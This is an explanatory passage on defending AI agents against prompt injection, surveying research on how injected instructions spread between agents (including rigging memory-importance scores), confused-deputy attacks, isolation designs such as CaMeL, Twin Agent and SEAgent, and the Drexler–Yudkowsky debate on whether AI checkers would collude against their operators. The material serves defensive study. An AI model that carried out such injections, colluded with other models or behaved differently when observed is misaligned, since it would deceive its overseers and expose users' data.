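The contract can leave through the mail server even though the server is on the allowlist. An allowlist controls which systems a component contacts directly, but its reach also includes whatever those systems can contact. If C(*x*) is the set of systems that *x* may contact, and C applied to a set means all the contacts of its members, then

reach(*x*) = C(*x*) ∪ C(C(*x*)) ∪ C(C(C(*x*))) ∪ …

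where the series continues until it adds nothing new. The assistant's list may have three entries, but the mail server can deliver to any address in the world. The difference is the one Miller and Shapiro drew between permission and authority.

The formula gives a cautious estimate because it assumes that every contact passes on anything it receives, when many programs pass on very little. A payment program that accepts only an invoice number and pays only registered suppliers is a much safer contact than a general mail server. An engineer can reduce reach by choosing contacts that each do one narrow job, or by placing a narrow program in front of a broad one. A service that strangers also use is a poor choice because an attacker may have an account there.

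A component's reach can also grow without any change to the component itself. If the company connects its document store to a public sharing service, the assistant gains a route to the outside, even though its own allowlist has not changed. Someone has to review the connections of neighbouring systems too.

A component's reach is especially hard to estimate when it can send messages to another AI component. Unlike a payment program, which does only what its code allows, a second agent may use any of its privileges if a message persuades it to.

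### How hostile instructions spread between agents

In a group of agents, each one's output becomes part of another's context, so a prompt injection can pass from agent to agent. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a prompt that tells an agent to repeat the prompt to the agents it talks to. Lee and Tiwari placed it in one agent in a simulated society whose members met and talked freely. The spread was limited at first, and the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

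The text lasted longer and spread faster when it also targeted the agents' memory. The agents used a model to score how important each memory was, and they retrieved important memories more often. The researchers added an instruction telling the scoring model to give the text the top score. GPT-4o then gave it 10 out of 10 every time, and GPT-3.5 gave it an average of 9.84, so agents kept retrieving it. Limiting what agents may write to memory would therefore also slow the spread between them.

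Images can also spread an attack. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an experiment called Agent Smith, in which an adversarial image passed through the memory and conversations of agents that can process images. The agents met in random pairs, according to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026).

Researchers often describe such spread with the mathematics of epidemics. The reproduction number *R* is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If *R* is below 1, a single affected agent leads in a large group to an expected total of

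1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

affected agents, and the spread then dies out. If *R* is above 1, each generation is larger than the last until the group runs out of unaffected members.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated *R* for unsupported claims in groups under adversarial conditions. Without a defence, *R* was 0.86 in a ring, where each agent has only local contacts, and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many links. By the formula, one affected agent in the ring would lead to about seven in total. In the scale-free network, the tenth generation alone would have nearly seven new cases. A defence that adjusted how the agents interacted kept *R* below 1 in every pattern tested.

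The epidemic model is a rough fit for real agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) applied one to recorded five-round attacks on groups of five agents, connected as a star, a chain or a fully linked group, and found that it could reproduce the average course of adoption. This is a small test for a model used mainly to predict what happens in large groups.

### Fewer links and their cost

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured what removing links costs. Six agents based on GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions together. The researchers took 500 questions that the group got right, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. They then took 500 questions that the group got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. For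 each pattern of links they computed

score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *f*(*i*) ÷ √*d*(*i*),

where *N* is the number of agents, *f*(*i*) is 1 if changing agent *i* flipped the group's result and 0 if it did not, and *d*(*i*) is the agent's number of links.

A wrong answer had the most influence when every agent was linked to every other. Linking the agents in a simple chain instead lowered its influence score by up to 19%. The number of flipped answers probably fell by more, because the score is divided by √*d*(*i*), which lowers it for agents in densely linked groups. But correct answers also spread less well along a chain, and full connection raised their score by 10.5%. The groups were most accurate with a moderate number of links.

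Shen and colleagues conclude that accurate agents should have many links and error-prone ones few. An engineer could apply the same idea to security by giving very few outgoing links to an agent exposed to untrusted content, such as one that reads strangers' mail. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it used an old model and tested wrong answers, which other agents may notice and correct. An attacker can write an instruction that tells agents to repeat it, and can choose which agent receives it. *NetSafe*, a study cited by *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, did test attacks and also found that the pattern of links affected vulnerability.

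In studies of this kind, agents with more links usually also exchange more messages. Unless researchers hold the volume of messages constant, they cannot tell whether the pattern of links or the volume of messages caused the difference. This matters less to an operator deciding whether to remove a link, since removing it reduces both the number of links and the number of messages.

Some groups of agents may not need to communicate at all. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* cites work finding that debate between agents does not consistently give better answers than having them work separately and vote. Where voting works as well, the operator can cut every link between the agents.

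Attacks that spread slowly have received little study. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security into a grid by the part of the system they concerned and by how quickly the attack took effect. The papers made 144 entries in the grid. Only nine entries concerned attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant and that target coordination between agents, outside suppliers or governance. One person did the sorting, so the exact count is uncertain.

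### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

In these experiments, somebody plants an error or a hostile instruction in an agent. AI components with unintended aims might instead choose to cooperate against their operators. Using one model to check another's work is worthless if the two collude. Many researchers have dismissed such designs because they expect highly capable systems to collude.

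In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates an argument against this view from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. The argument concerns question-answering systems that have superhuman abilities but have not been shown to be trustworthy. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and, for each, an opposite condition that makes it harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
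|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Participants with similar histories and aims | Participants with different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Communication through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
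| All of them know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of the circumstances that matter |

His first premise is that collusion depends on such conditions among machines as well as people. Conspiring becomes riskier for auditors as the conspiracy needs more members, and riskier still if they are rivals who cannot communicate.

The next premise is that developers can decide what information each system receives in training and in use, and which systems can exchange messages. They can also use fixed models that keep no record of earlier questions, so that each answer is a one-off decision. Most of these measures limit knowledge, memory or communication, which least privilege would recommend anyway.

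Drexler then argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column. Answers will be better if several different systems compete to propose them. Critics with different training will catch more mistakes, and any one of them could expose a deception. Engineers also prefer few connections between parts because each connection is a dependency that can fail. Drexler thinks this design is practical enough for wide adoption, whereas developers might avoid a safe design that was expensive and unnatural.

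Drexler concludes that a group of systems can give trustworthy answers even though no single member is trustworthy. His argument still needs some goodwill or honesty in the members, since he describes it as using the imperfect alignment that developers have achieved in each system.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on diversity. Suppose a deception fails if any one of *n* critics reports it, and each critic independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The deception survives with probability

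0.8^*n*,

which is about 11% for ten critics and 1% for twenty. If the critics are copies of one model that always decide alike, the probability stays at 80% however many there are.

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler accepts that copies of a model given the same input will "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same deceptive answer. In reply, Adam Jermyn said he thought real collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. This matters because companies often run many copies of one model, and models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

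### Whether capable systems would coordinate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, answered Drexler with what he called the standard argument. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting people to make twenty much smarter entities betray one another when all of them would do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed. The entities do not want the outcome that people want, and they may find a strategy that nobody foresaw, such as each simulating what the others would probably do and cooperating if enough of them would.

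That strategy needs no messages, so if it works, limiting communication gives little protection against systems that can predict one another. Protection then depends on the conditions about diversity and shared knowledge. Yudkowsky also doubted that diversity would help, because systems with different aims can still gain by cooperating. He thought one system would have a reason to betray another only if they wanted exactly opposite things, and that current training methods were far too imprecise to produce such aims. For example, a critic trained to find faults in a proposer's answers may not end up with that aim.

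Drexler had already described his case as a "there-exists argument against a for-all proposition" in the post that Yudkowsky was answering. His opponents claim that capable systems would collude under every arrangement, so he needs only one arrangement that works, and an example of a similar one that fails doesn't refute his argument. In another comment, he denied that his argument requires systems of limited intelligence. Drexler replied to Yudkowsky that he saw no argument against his proposal in Yudkowsky's answer, and that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem".

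Yudkowsky doubted that developers could, with the methods they have, find a set of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, though he granted that such a set is possible and did not expect a formal proof. He could believe that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler answered that weaker systems could still excel at engineering design, planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences in advance.

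A developer who wants to rely on such a group has to be able to build it and to know that it is not colluding, so Drexler needs to show more than that one could exist. Jermyn similarly called the there-exists standard "somewhat unhelpful", because people have to choose the approaches most likely to work. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, pointed out that a very capable system may behave perfectly under observation and differently elsewhere, so the other systems in the group would also need some way to examine its workings. Drexler's argument does succeed against anyone who rejects all such designs on principle, but it does not show how likely a particular design is to work. The experiments on spread do not settle this either, because their agents were far less capable and had no shared plan.

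Suppose a second model checks an AI office assistant's outgoing mail. The company can choose a model from a different developer, show it only the draft and the task, and accept only "approve" or "reject" as its answer. Each answer then carries a single bit, which leaves the checker little room to send the assistant a message. The assistant has more room to send the checker a message, because it writes the draft that the checker reads.

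## Separating powers that are dangerous together

A company that runs an assistant and a checker as separate models has to decide which privileges each one gets, and it needs to judge those privileges in combination. An assistant that can read strangers' mail, read the supplier contract and send mail gives an attacker a way to steal the contract, by sending an email that tricks the assistant into replying with it. Removing any one of the three privileges prevents this. The attacker's email doesn't reach an assistant that cannot read strangers' mail. An assistant with no access to secrets has nothing to leak, and one that cannot send anything cannot pass the contract on, even if it is deceived.

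### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Willison advises users to avoid this combination entirely, because nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in the content it reads.

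A single tool can supply all three parts. GitHub's official server for MCP, a protocol that connects tools to models, could read public issues, which an attacker can file. It could also read private code and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. The ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook, because any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image or opens a link the user clicks.

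Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. That does not help people who combine tools from several vendors. One tool may read mail and another fetch web pages, and neither vendor controls which other tools the user connects to its own.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts with the example of an email bot, much like the office assistant, that reads new mail from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. The rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), is that an agent should have "no more than two" of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state (altering something, such as a file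 or a booking) or communicating externally. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

| | Willison | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
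| Effect | External communication that could carry data out | Any external communication or change of state |
| Period | Not specified | One session |
| Task that needs all three | Avoid it | Supervise the agent |

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes Meta's rule as a generalisation of Willison's combination. An agent with Willison's three parts also has Meta's three properties, but the reverse is not true. Willison's combination concerns data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage an attacker does inside the company.

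### Harm that each rule permits

The office assistant breaks both rules. The company could satisfy Willison's rule by blocking every way the assistant can reach outsiders. The assistant would still read strangers' mail and be able to change the company's files and calendar, so a hostile email could make it delete the contract and cancel the week's meetings. No data would leave the company, but Meta's rule would still forbid this arrangement because the assistant has untrusted input, private data and the power to change state.

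Meta's rule permits other harm. Suppose a different assistant has no access to private data, but browses the web and posts on the company's public account. A hostile page could make it publish a false announcement. The diagram that Conffab reproduces labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong for this pair. The rule would cover this case if the company classed its public account as a sensitive system, because the assistant would then have all three properties. The rule's protection therefore depends on how the company classifies its systems.

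An agent with clean inputs, access to private data and a mail tool also passes, although it can attach the wrong file by mistake. If it has an unintended aim, it can also start sending data out without receiving a hostile email.

Applying the limit only within a session leaves another gap. The assistant could read strangers' mail and save notes on Monday, without access to the contract, then read the contract and send mail on Tuesday, without opening anything from outside. Each session has only two of the properties, but a stranger's email could plant instructions in Monday's notes that direct what the assistant does on Tuesday. To close this gap, the company has to treat memory as untrusted input whenever untrusted text may have influenced it.

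### One model that reads and one that acts

The employee wants her assistant to read mail from strangers and send messages, so the company may prefer to give these privileges to separate components. This helps only if there are limits on what the components can pass to each other. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app with access to Gmail credentials can pass them to an app with internet access.

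In 2023 Willison proposed a stricter division, the Dual LLM pattern. Only a privileged model can call tools, and it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text instead, and ordinary code passes data between the two models.

Suppose the employee again asks for a summary of the night's mail, this time to be sent to Priya. The privileged model reads only this request. It decides to fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result to Priya. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, but the privileged model receives only a reference to it, such as SUMMARY-1. The privileged model calls the mail tool with Priya's address and the reference, and the code replaces the reference with the summary just before sending.

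The instruction hidden in the invoice email may deceive the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for finding the contract. The attacker can change the summary's contents but not its recipient.

The content of a tool's arguments remains a weak point. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a 2025 system built on the same division, in which the privileged model fixes the order of tool calls before anything reads untrusted text. In their test, a homeowner asked a smart-home agent to give his daughter access to the house and to take her ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the plan ran as written and gave the attacker access. CaMeL can also apply policies to arguments, but a policy requiring the ID to come from the homeowner himself would have blocked his request, because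 he had told the agent to take the ID from a message.

The division also fails if untrusted text reaches the planning model. When Ji and colleagues put hostile text into documents that IsolateGPT's planning hub retrieved, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm.

### What each design forbids

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) catalogues ways to build agents along these lines. The main designs differ in how much information from untrusted content they allow to reach the acting model. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes strict separation, planning first and restricted messages, and adds its own design, which uses short hints. Christodorescu and colleagues describe agents that write their plan as a program, so that engineers can check it with standard code analysis before it runs.

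| Design | What it forbids | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | Any untrusted content in the acting model's context | Move or process text whose meaning does not affect the next step, such as sending a summary to a named colleague |
| Plan first | New kinds of step after the agent reads untrusted content | Follow steps that are clear from the request, even if details such as a date come from an email |
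| Plan as code | Steps and branches that are not in the program | Handle conditions that the planner foresaw, if the tools have clear meanings |
| Restricted messages | Anything except a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list | Choose between known options, such as whether to treat an email as a meeting request |
| Short hints | Messages above a set length | Respond to details that nobody could foresee, such as the symptoms of a software bug |

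Planning first works well for the office assistant's summary because the employee's request implies every step. Debugging is a poor fit because the programmer has to see the last error message before deciding what to try next.

CaMeL's effect on task completion also depends on the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without a defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured completion rates of 30.9% with CaMeL and 61.9% without a defence. They allowed CaMeL three retries instead of ten, but they put its usual rate at only about 35%.

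### Biba's integrity rule

These designs apply an older principle about trust. In a 1977 report, Biba set out a model for protecting data against improper changes. It gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far others may rely on it. For an AI component, the model comes down to two rules:

component's level after reading = min(its level before, level of the data)

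action allowed only if component's level ≥ level the action requires.

The office assistant starts the day at a high trust level. When it opens a stranger's email, its level drops to that of the email. The drop doesn't depend on whether the email is hostile or whether the model noticed anything odd. At the lower level, the assistant may not authorise a payment or delete a file unless a trusted source endorses the action, for example if the employee confirms it.

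If the rule were applied strictly, the assistant could do nothing important after its first email from outside unless the company wiped its context. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, note that an earlier project, LOMAC, faced the same conflict between security and usefulness when it applied Biba's rule to ordinary operating systems.

### Tracing labels through a task

FIDES, a 2025 system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, applies Biba's idea to individual pieces of data. This is a form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where it may go or what it may influence. FIDES tracks both integrity and confidentiality. If confidentiality is a list of permitted recipients, the usual way to label something made from *x* and *y* is

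integrity = min(integrity of *x*, integrity of *y*)

recipients = recipients of *x* ∩ recipients of *y*.

The following table traces such labels through the summary for Priya.

| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted recipients | Planner's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee types her request | Request, with Priya's name | High | All staff | High |
| Code fetches the mail and stores it out of the planner's sight | Emails | Low | All staff | High |
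| The quarantined model writes the summary | Summary | Low | All staff | High |
| The planner calls the mail tool | Priya's address | High | All staff | High |

The system allows the last call because the planner's integrity level is still high, the address comes from the employee, and Priya is allowed to receive the summary. The message body has low integrity, but the company can allow that in a message to a colleague. If the planner had read the emails itself, its integrity level would have fallen to low, and the system would have refused to send anything, even to Priya.

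Suppose the quarantined model also used the supplier contract, which only the purchasing department may read. Only that department may then receive the summary, so the call fails if Priya works elsewhere. An attempt to send the contract to an outsider fails for the same reason.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt list two guarantees for FIDES. Integrity noninterference means that low-integrity data cannot affect the decisions the system protects. Explicit secrecy means that secret data does not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to have it. Narisetty and colleagues give no headline figure for FIDES's overhead, and they note that an existing agent has to adopt its planner. They also warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. This reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults.

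### Influence without copying

Untrusted data can affect the choice of an action without being copied into it. This is called an implicit flow. Suppose the employee tells the assistant to cancel the order if the supplier's email reports a delay. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a single "yes". The planner then cancels the order, using an order number from a trusted source. Whoever wrote the email decided that the cancellation would happen, even though it contains nothing from the email.

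Secrets can leak in the same way, and explicit secrecy does not rule this out. If a program opens a public web page once when the contract price is above £1 million and twice when it is below, the page's owner can learn something about the price from the number of visits. Each such choice can reveal one yes-or-no fact, so twenty choices can distinguish 2^20 (1,048,576) possibilities, which is enough to reveal any six-digit code.

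Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and the other through an error that the attacker triggered. Systems that track only direct copying miss such leaks by design. A monitor that observes only tool calls also cannot observe how a model turned a stranger's sentence into an argument that looks trustworthy.

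Many ordinary requests require untrusted text to influence what the assistant does. For example, an employee who asks her assistant to add meeting requests to her calendar wants outsiders' emails to change that calendar. CaMeL and similar systems ask the user to confirm such actions, but people tire of confirming, and an attacker can try to mislead them. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an engineer can secure.

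### Short hints instead of full text

Hu and colleagues accept that some influence has to get through, and limit how much. Their Twin Agent design has two almost identical agents. The Explore Agent reads untrusted text but cannot act. The Safe Agent acts but never reads that text. Both receive the Safe Agent's history, so the Explore Agent has to pass on only what is missing for the next step. In effect, it looks for a hint *h* that minimises

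difference(action given *h*, action given all the text), with length(*h*) ≤ *b*,

where *b* is the hint budget in characters. The researchers do not calculate this minimum. They prompt the Explore Agent to give only missing facts, and to give no hint when the Safe Agent can manage without one.

The design assumes that attackers need long texts to persuade the newest models. A second model also screens each hint for attacks, and the Safe Agent's prompt tells it to treat hints as background, not commands.

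One test used 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The researchers inserted an instruction into each task's bug report to write a secret code into a file or delete a file. The Safe Agent could read the source code but not the report. The researchers set a budget of 100 characters for this test and for 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, and 200 characters for AgentDojo.

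| Benchmark | Model | Design | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
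| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The version without hints scored zero because an agent that cannot learn anything about a bug cannot fix it. In AgentDojo's Slack suite, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large loss that the average does not show because utility rose in the other three suites.

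The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack on SWE-bench, in which another model refined hints of up to 100 characters over 100 rounds. They then added text to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy the hint word for word, which it always did. In 57 of the 232 tasks, at least one malicious hint got past the screening, and in 11 of these (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. In one of these cases, the hint falsely stated that a file would not load because a certain string was missing from its end. A warning against obeying commands was little help because the hint contained no command.

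Hu and colleagues reran the 11 tasks five times each, and none of the 55 runs failed. They conclude that the earlier failures were random. That offers little reassurance if an attacker can file many bug reports. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.953^15, or about 51%.

Hu and colleagues varied the hint budget from 50 to 200 characters. Utility rose as hints got longer, and so did attack success in a worst-case test where the attacker wrote the hint directly. They measured utility on only 20 tasks, so the direction of the change in utility is more reliable than its size. At budgets of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. An operator could set a smaller budget for an agent that can delete files than for one that drafts replies, but Hu and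 colleagues offer no formal guarantee at any length.

### Rules over paths between agents

An attacker can also exploit a privilege by getting one agent to ask another to use it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installed a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent carried out the request. The smart-lock agent was a confused deputy, and a hostile web page could exploit it in the same way by taking over a benign search agent.

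Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to stop this with mandatory access control, which means access rules that the system imposes on every program and that the programs cannot change. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. It labels agents and databases too. While a task runs, ordinary code draws a graph of who has passed information to whom. Before each tool call, it compares the paths in the graph with its policies. One policy blocks any call when

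unverified agent → any number of steps → tool whose sensitivity is not low.

In the example, the path runs from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock, so SEAgent blocks the attempt to open the door. Checking only the last step would show a trusted agent using its own tool.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% without a defence to 0%. The rate was also 0% in every category of InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions. The evidence on attacks between agents is much more limited because it consists of case studies. Ji and colleagues also tested groups of agents on a benchmark, but without the labels and policies, so the test measured overhead and not whether the rules interfere with legitimate work.

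The usefulness test for single agents used API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. SEAgent did slightly better than an unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or with three or more, and worse on tasks with two. With the component that carries information between rounds switched on, SEAgent's average correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks it was 50.0%, against 74.4%.

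Without that component, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when the agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after consulting Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit most of its pages, so the label would remove the false alarms but also open a route for attackers. Results on API-Bank are also weak evidence about an office assistant, whose normal work is to read outsiders' messages and reply to them. If the company labelled the mail tool as sensitive, a policy against sensitive actions after untrusted input would block many of those replies.

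SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches, so a mislabelled tool or a kind of path nobody thought of gets through.

### Permission from everyone who influenced an action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt start from the permissions that a company has already given its people. In their system, Conflux, an action may go ahead only if everyone who influenced it has permission to perform it. If *X* is the set of people and agents whose information reached the action, then

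allowed actions = the intersection of the permissions of every member of *X*.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben may change that record. If the agent also reads a document from an outsider who has no such permission, Conflux refuses the update. Adding a contributor never expands the set of allowed actions. The rule resembles Biba's, but it keeps the names of those who contributed instead of reducing them to one level of trust, so a colleague may influence one action and not another.

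The order of tasks matters under this rule. If the employee asks her assistant to pay a registered supplier and summarise her mail, it should pay first, because once it has read a stranger's email, the stranger belongs to *X* and has no right to make payments. The assistant could also read the mail in a separate branch whose contents do not reach the payment.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an action cannot exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it, under five conditions:

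- Every action passes through the check.
- The records identify everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the intersection rule correctly.
- The system rechecks the exact action against current permissions just before carrying it out.
- The set *X* is known and not empty.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, *X* no longer includes the attacker. Someone who controls a mail gateway could also influence an agent by holding back a message, and ordinary records of authorship would not show it.

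A test on 351 symbolic cases, run without a language model, measured how much the quality of the records matters. In 208 cases the task could be done safely, in 95 it could not, and the other 48 were open to attack.

| Whose permissions the rule checks | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
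| Everyone who actually contributed | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Checking all possible authors was safe but blocked 35 legitimate tasks, because the average set had 8.62 members instead of 3.08. With exact records, those tasks were not blocked. The test assumes that such records exist and does not measure whether a real agent could complete its work under the rule. The AgentDojo runs reported by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt involved only reading, so they don't test whether Conflux stops harmful actions.

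The theorem treats another agent as one more source of influence. It does not cover agents that delegate tasks to one another or collude. It also leaves out messages, which Conflux governs by separate rules on who may receive information. Nor does it establish whether an action's recipient or amount is safe. A company that relied on the theorem alone would have no guarantee that the office assistant wouldn't email the supplier contract to a stranger.

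## The argument for defence in depth, premise by premise

Every limit described so far leaves some route open, so companies combine several of them with attack filters, training that makes the model more resistant, and human approval. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Every safeguard sometimes fails.
2. Different safeguards fail on different attacks.
3. An attacker has to get past all of them to cause the loss.
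4. Adding a safeguard does not weaken the others.

If all four premises hold, each added safeguard stops some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Each premise holds only under certain conditions, and a company that ignores those conditions can spend a lot on safeguards that barely lower its risk.

Defence in depth is older than computing. Armies have long placed forces in successive positions, so that an attacker who breaks through one loses time and strength before reaching the next. Nuclear engineers apply the same principle to accidents. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a nuclear plant needs surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. They also describe the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident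 normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

An accident gets through when weaknesses in the layers happen to line up, but an attacker can search for a way through. Layers also delay an attack, as in military defence, but the delay helps only if somebody notices the attack and responds while the remaining layers hold.

### Every safeguard sometimes fails

A fixed rule can still fail. It covers only what it forbids, which is why the calendar remained a way around the ban on outside mail, and it holds only while its assumptions are true. Dung and Mai add that fallible people write safety software and run it on hardware that can break, so nobody can make a technique arbitrarily reliable.

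Defences inside the model fail more openly, though the newest models fail so rarely on a single attempt that one might stop worrying about them. How much a low rate is worth depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for a leading model of late 2025. The table compares them with this formula and with a second calculation, which is explained below the table.

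| Attempts | Measured success rate | If attempts were independent | If 37% of cases never fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than it would have if the attempts were independent. A likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to break than others. The last column assumes that 37% of the cases resist every attack and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. Its values are very close to the measurements, but three data points cannot confirm this assumption, and other patterns would fit too.

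The attempts may also resemble one another. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times over. If a hundred variants of one idea fail, both the attacker and the defender have learned little about how the model would respond to a different one.

The rates in the table are more likely to come from a tool-use benchmark by the security company Gray Swan than from coding tests, although Narisetty and colleagues describe them as coding results. The benchmark also measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) gives different figures for coding: 0.3% to 0.7% after one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% after 200. Gray Swan selected attacks for the benchmark that expert testers had refined against leading models and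 that worked on more than one of them.

Nobody can extend this series to current models, because Anthropic has retired the benchmark, saying its models were at or near the maximum score. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers who had 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 38%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

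Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Gemini. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models have improved greatly, but a company that chooses a different one may get little of that improvement.

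A more persistent attacker still succeeds against the best models. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, only 0.56% of the attempts against it succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that would have happened in about 27 scenarios.

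Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for an attack on one company, but somebody who sends the same email to a thousand companies also makes a thousand attempts, and each company sees only one of them.

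### Different safeguards fail on different attacks

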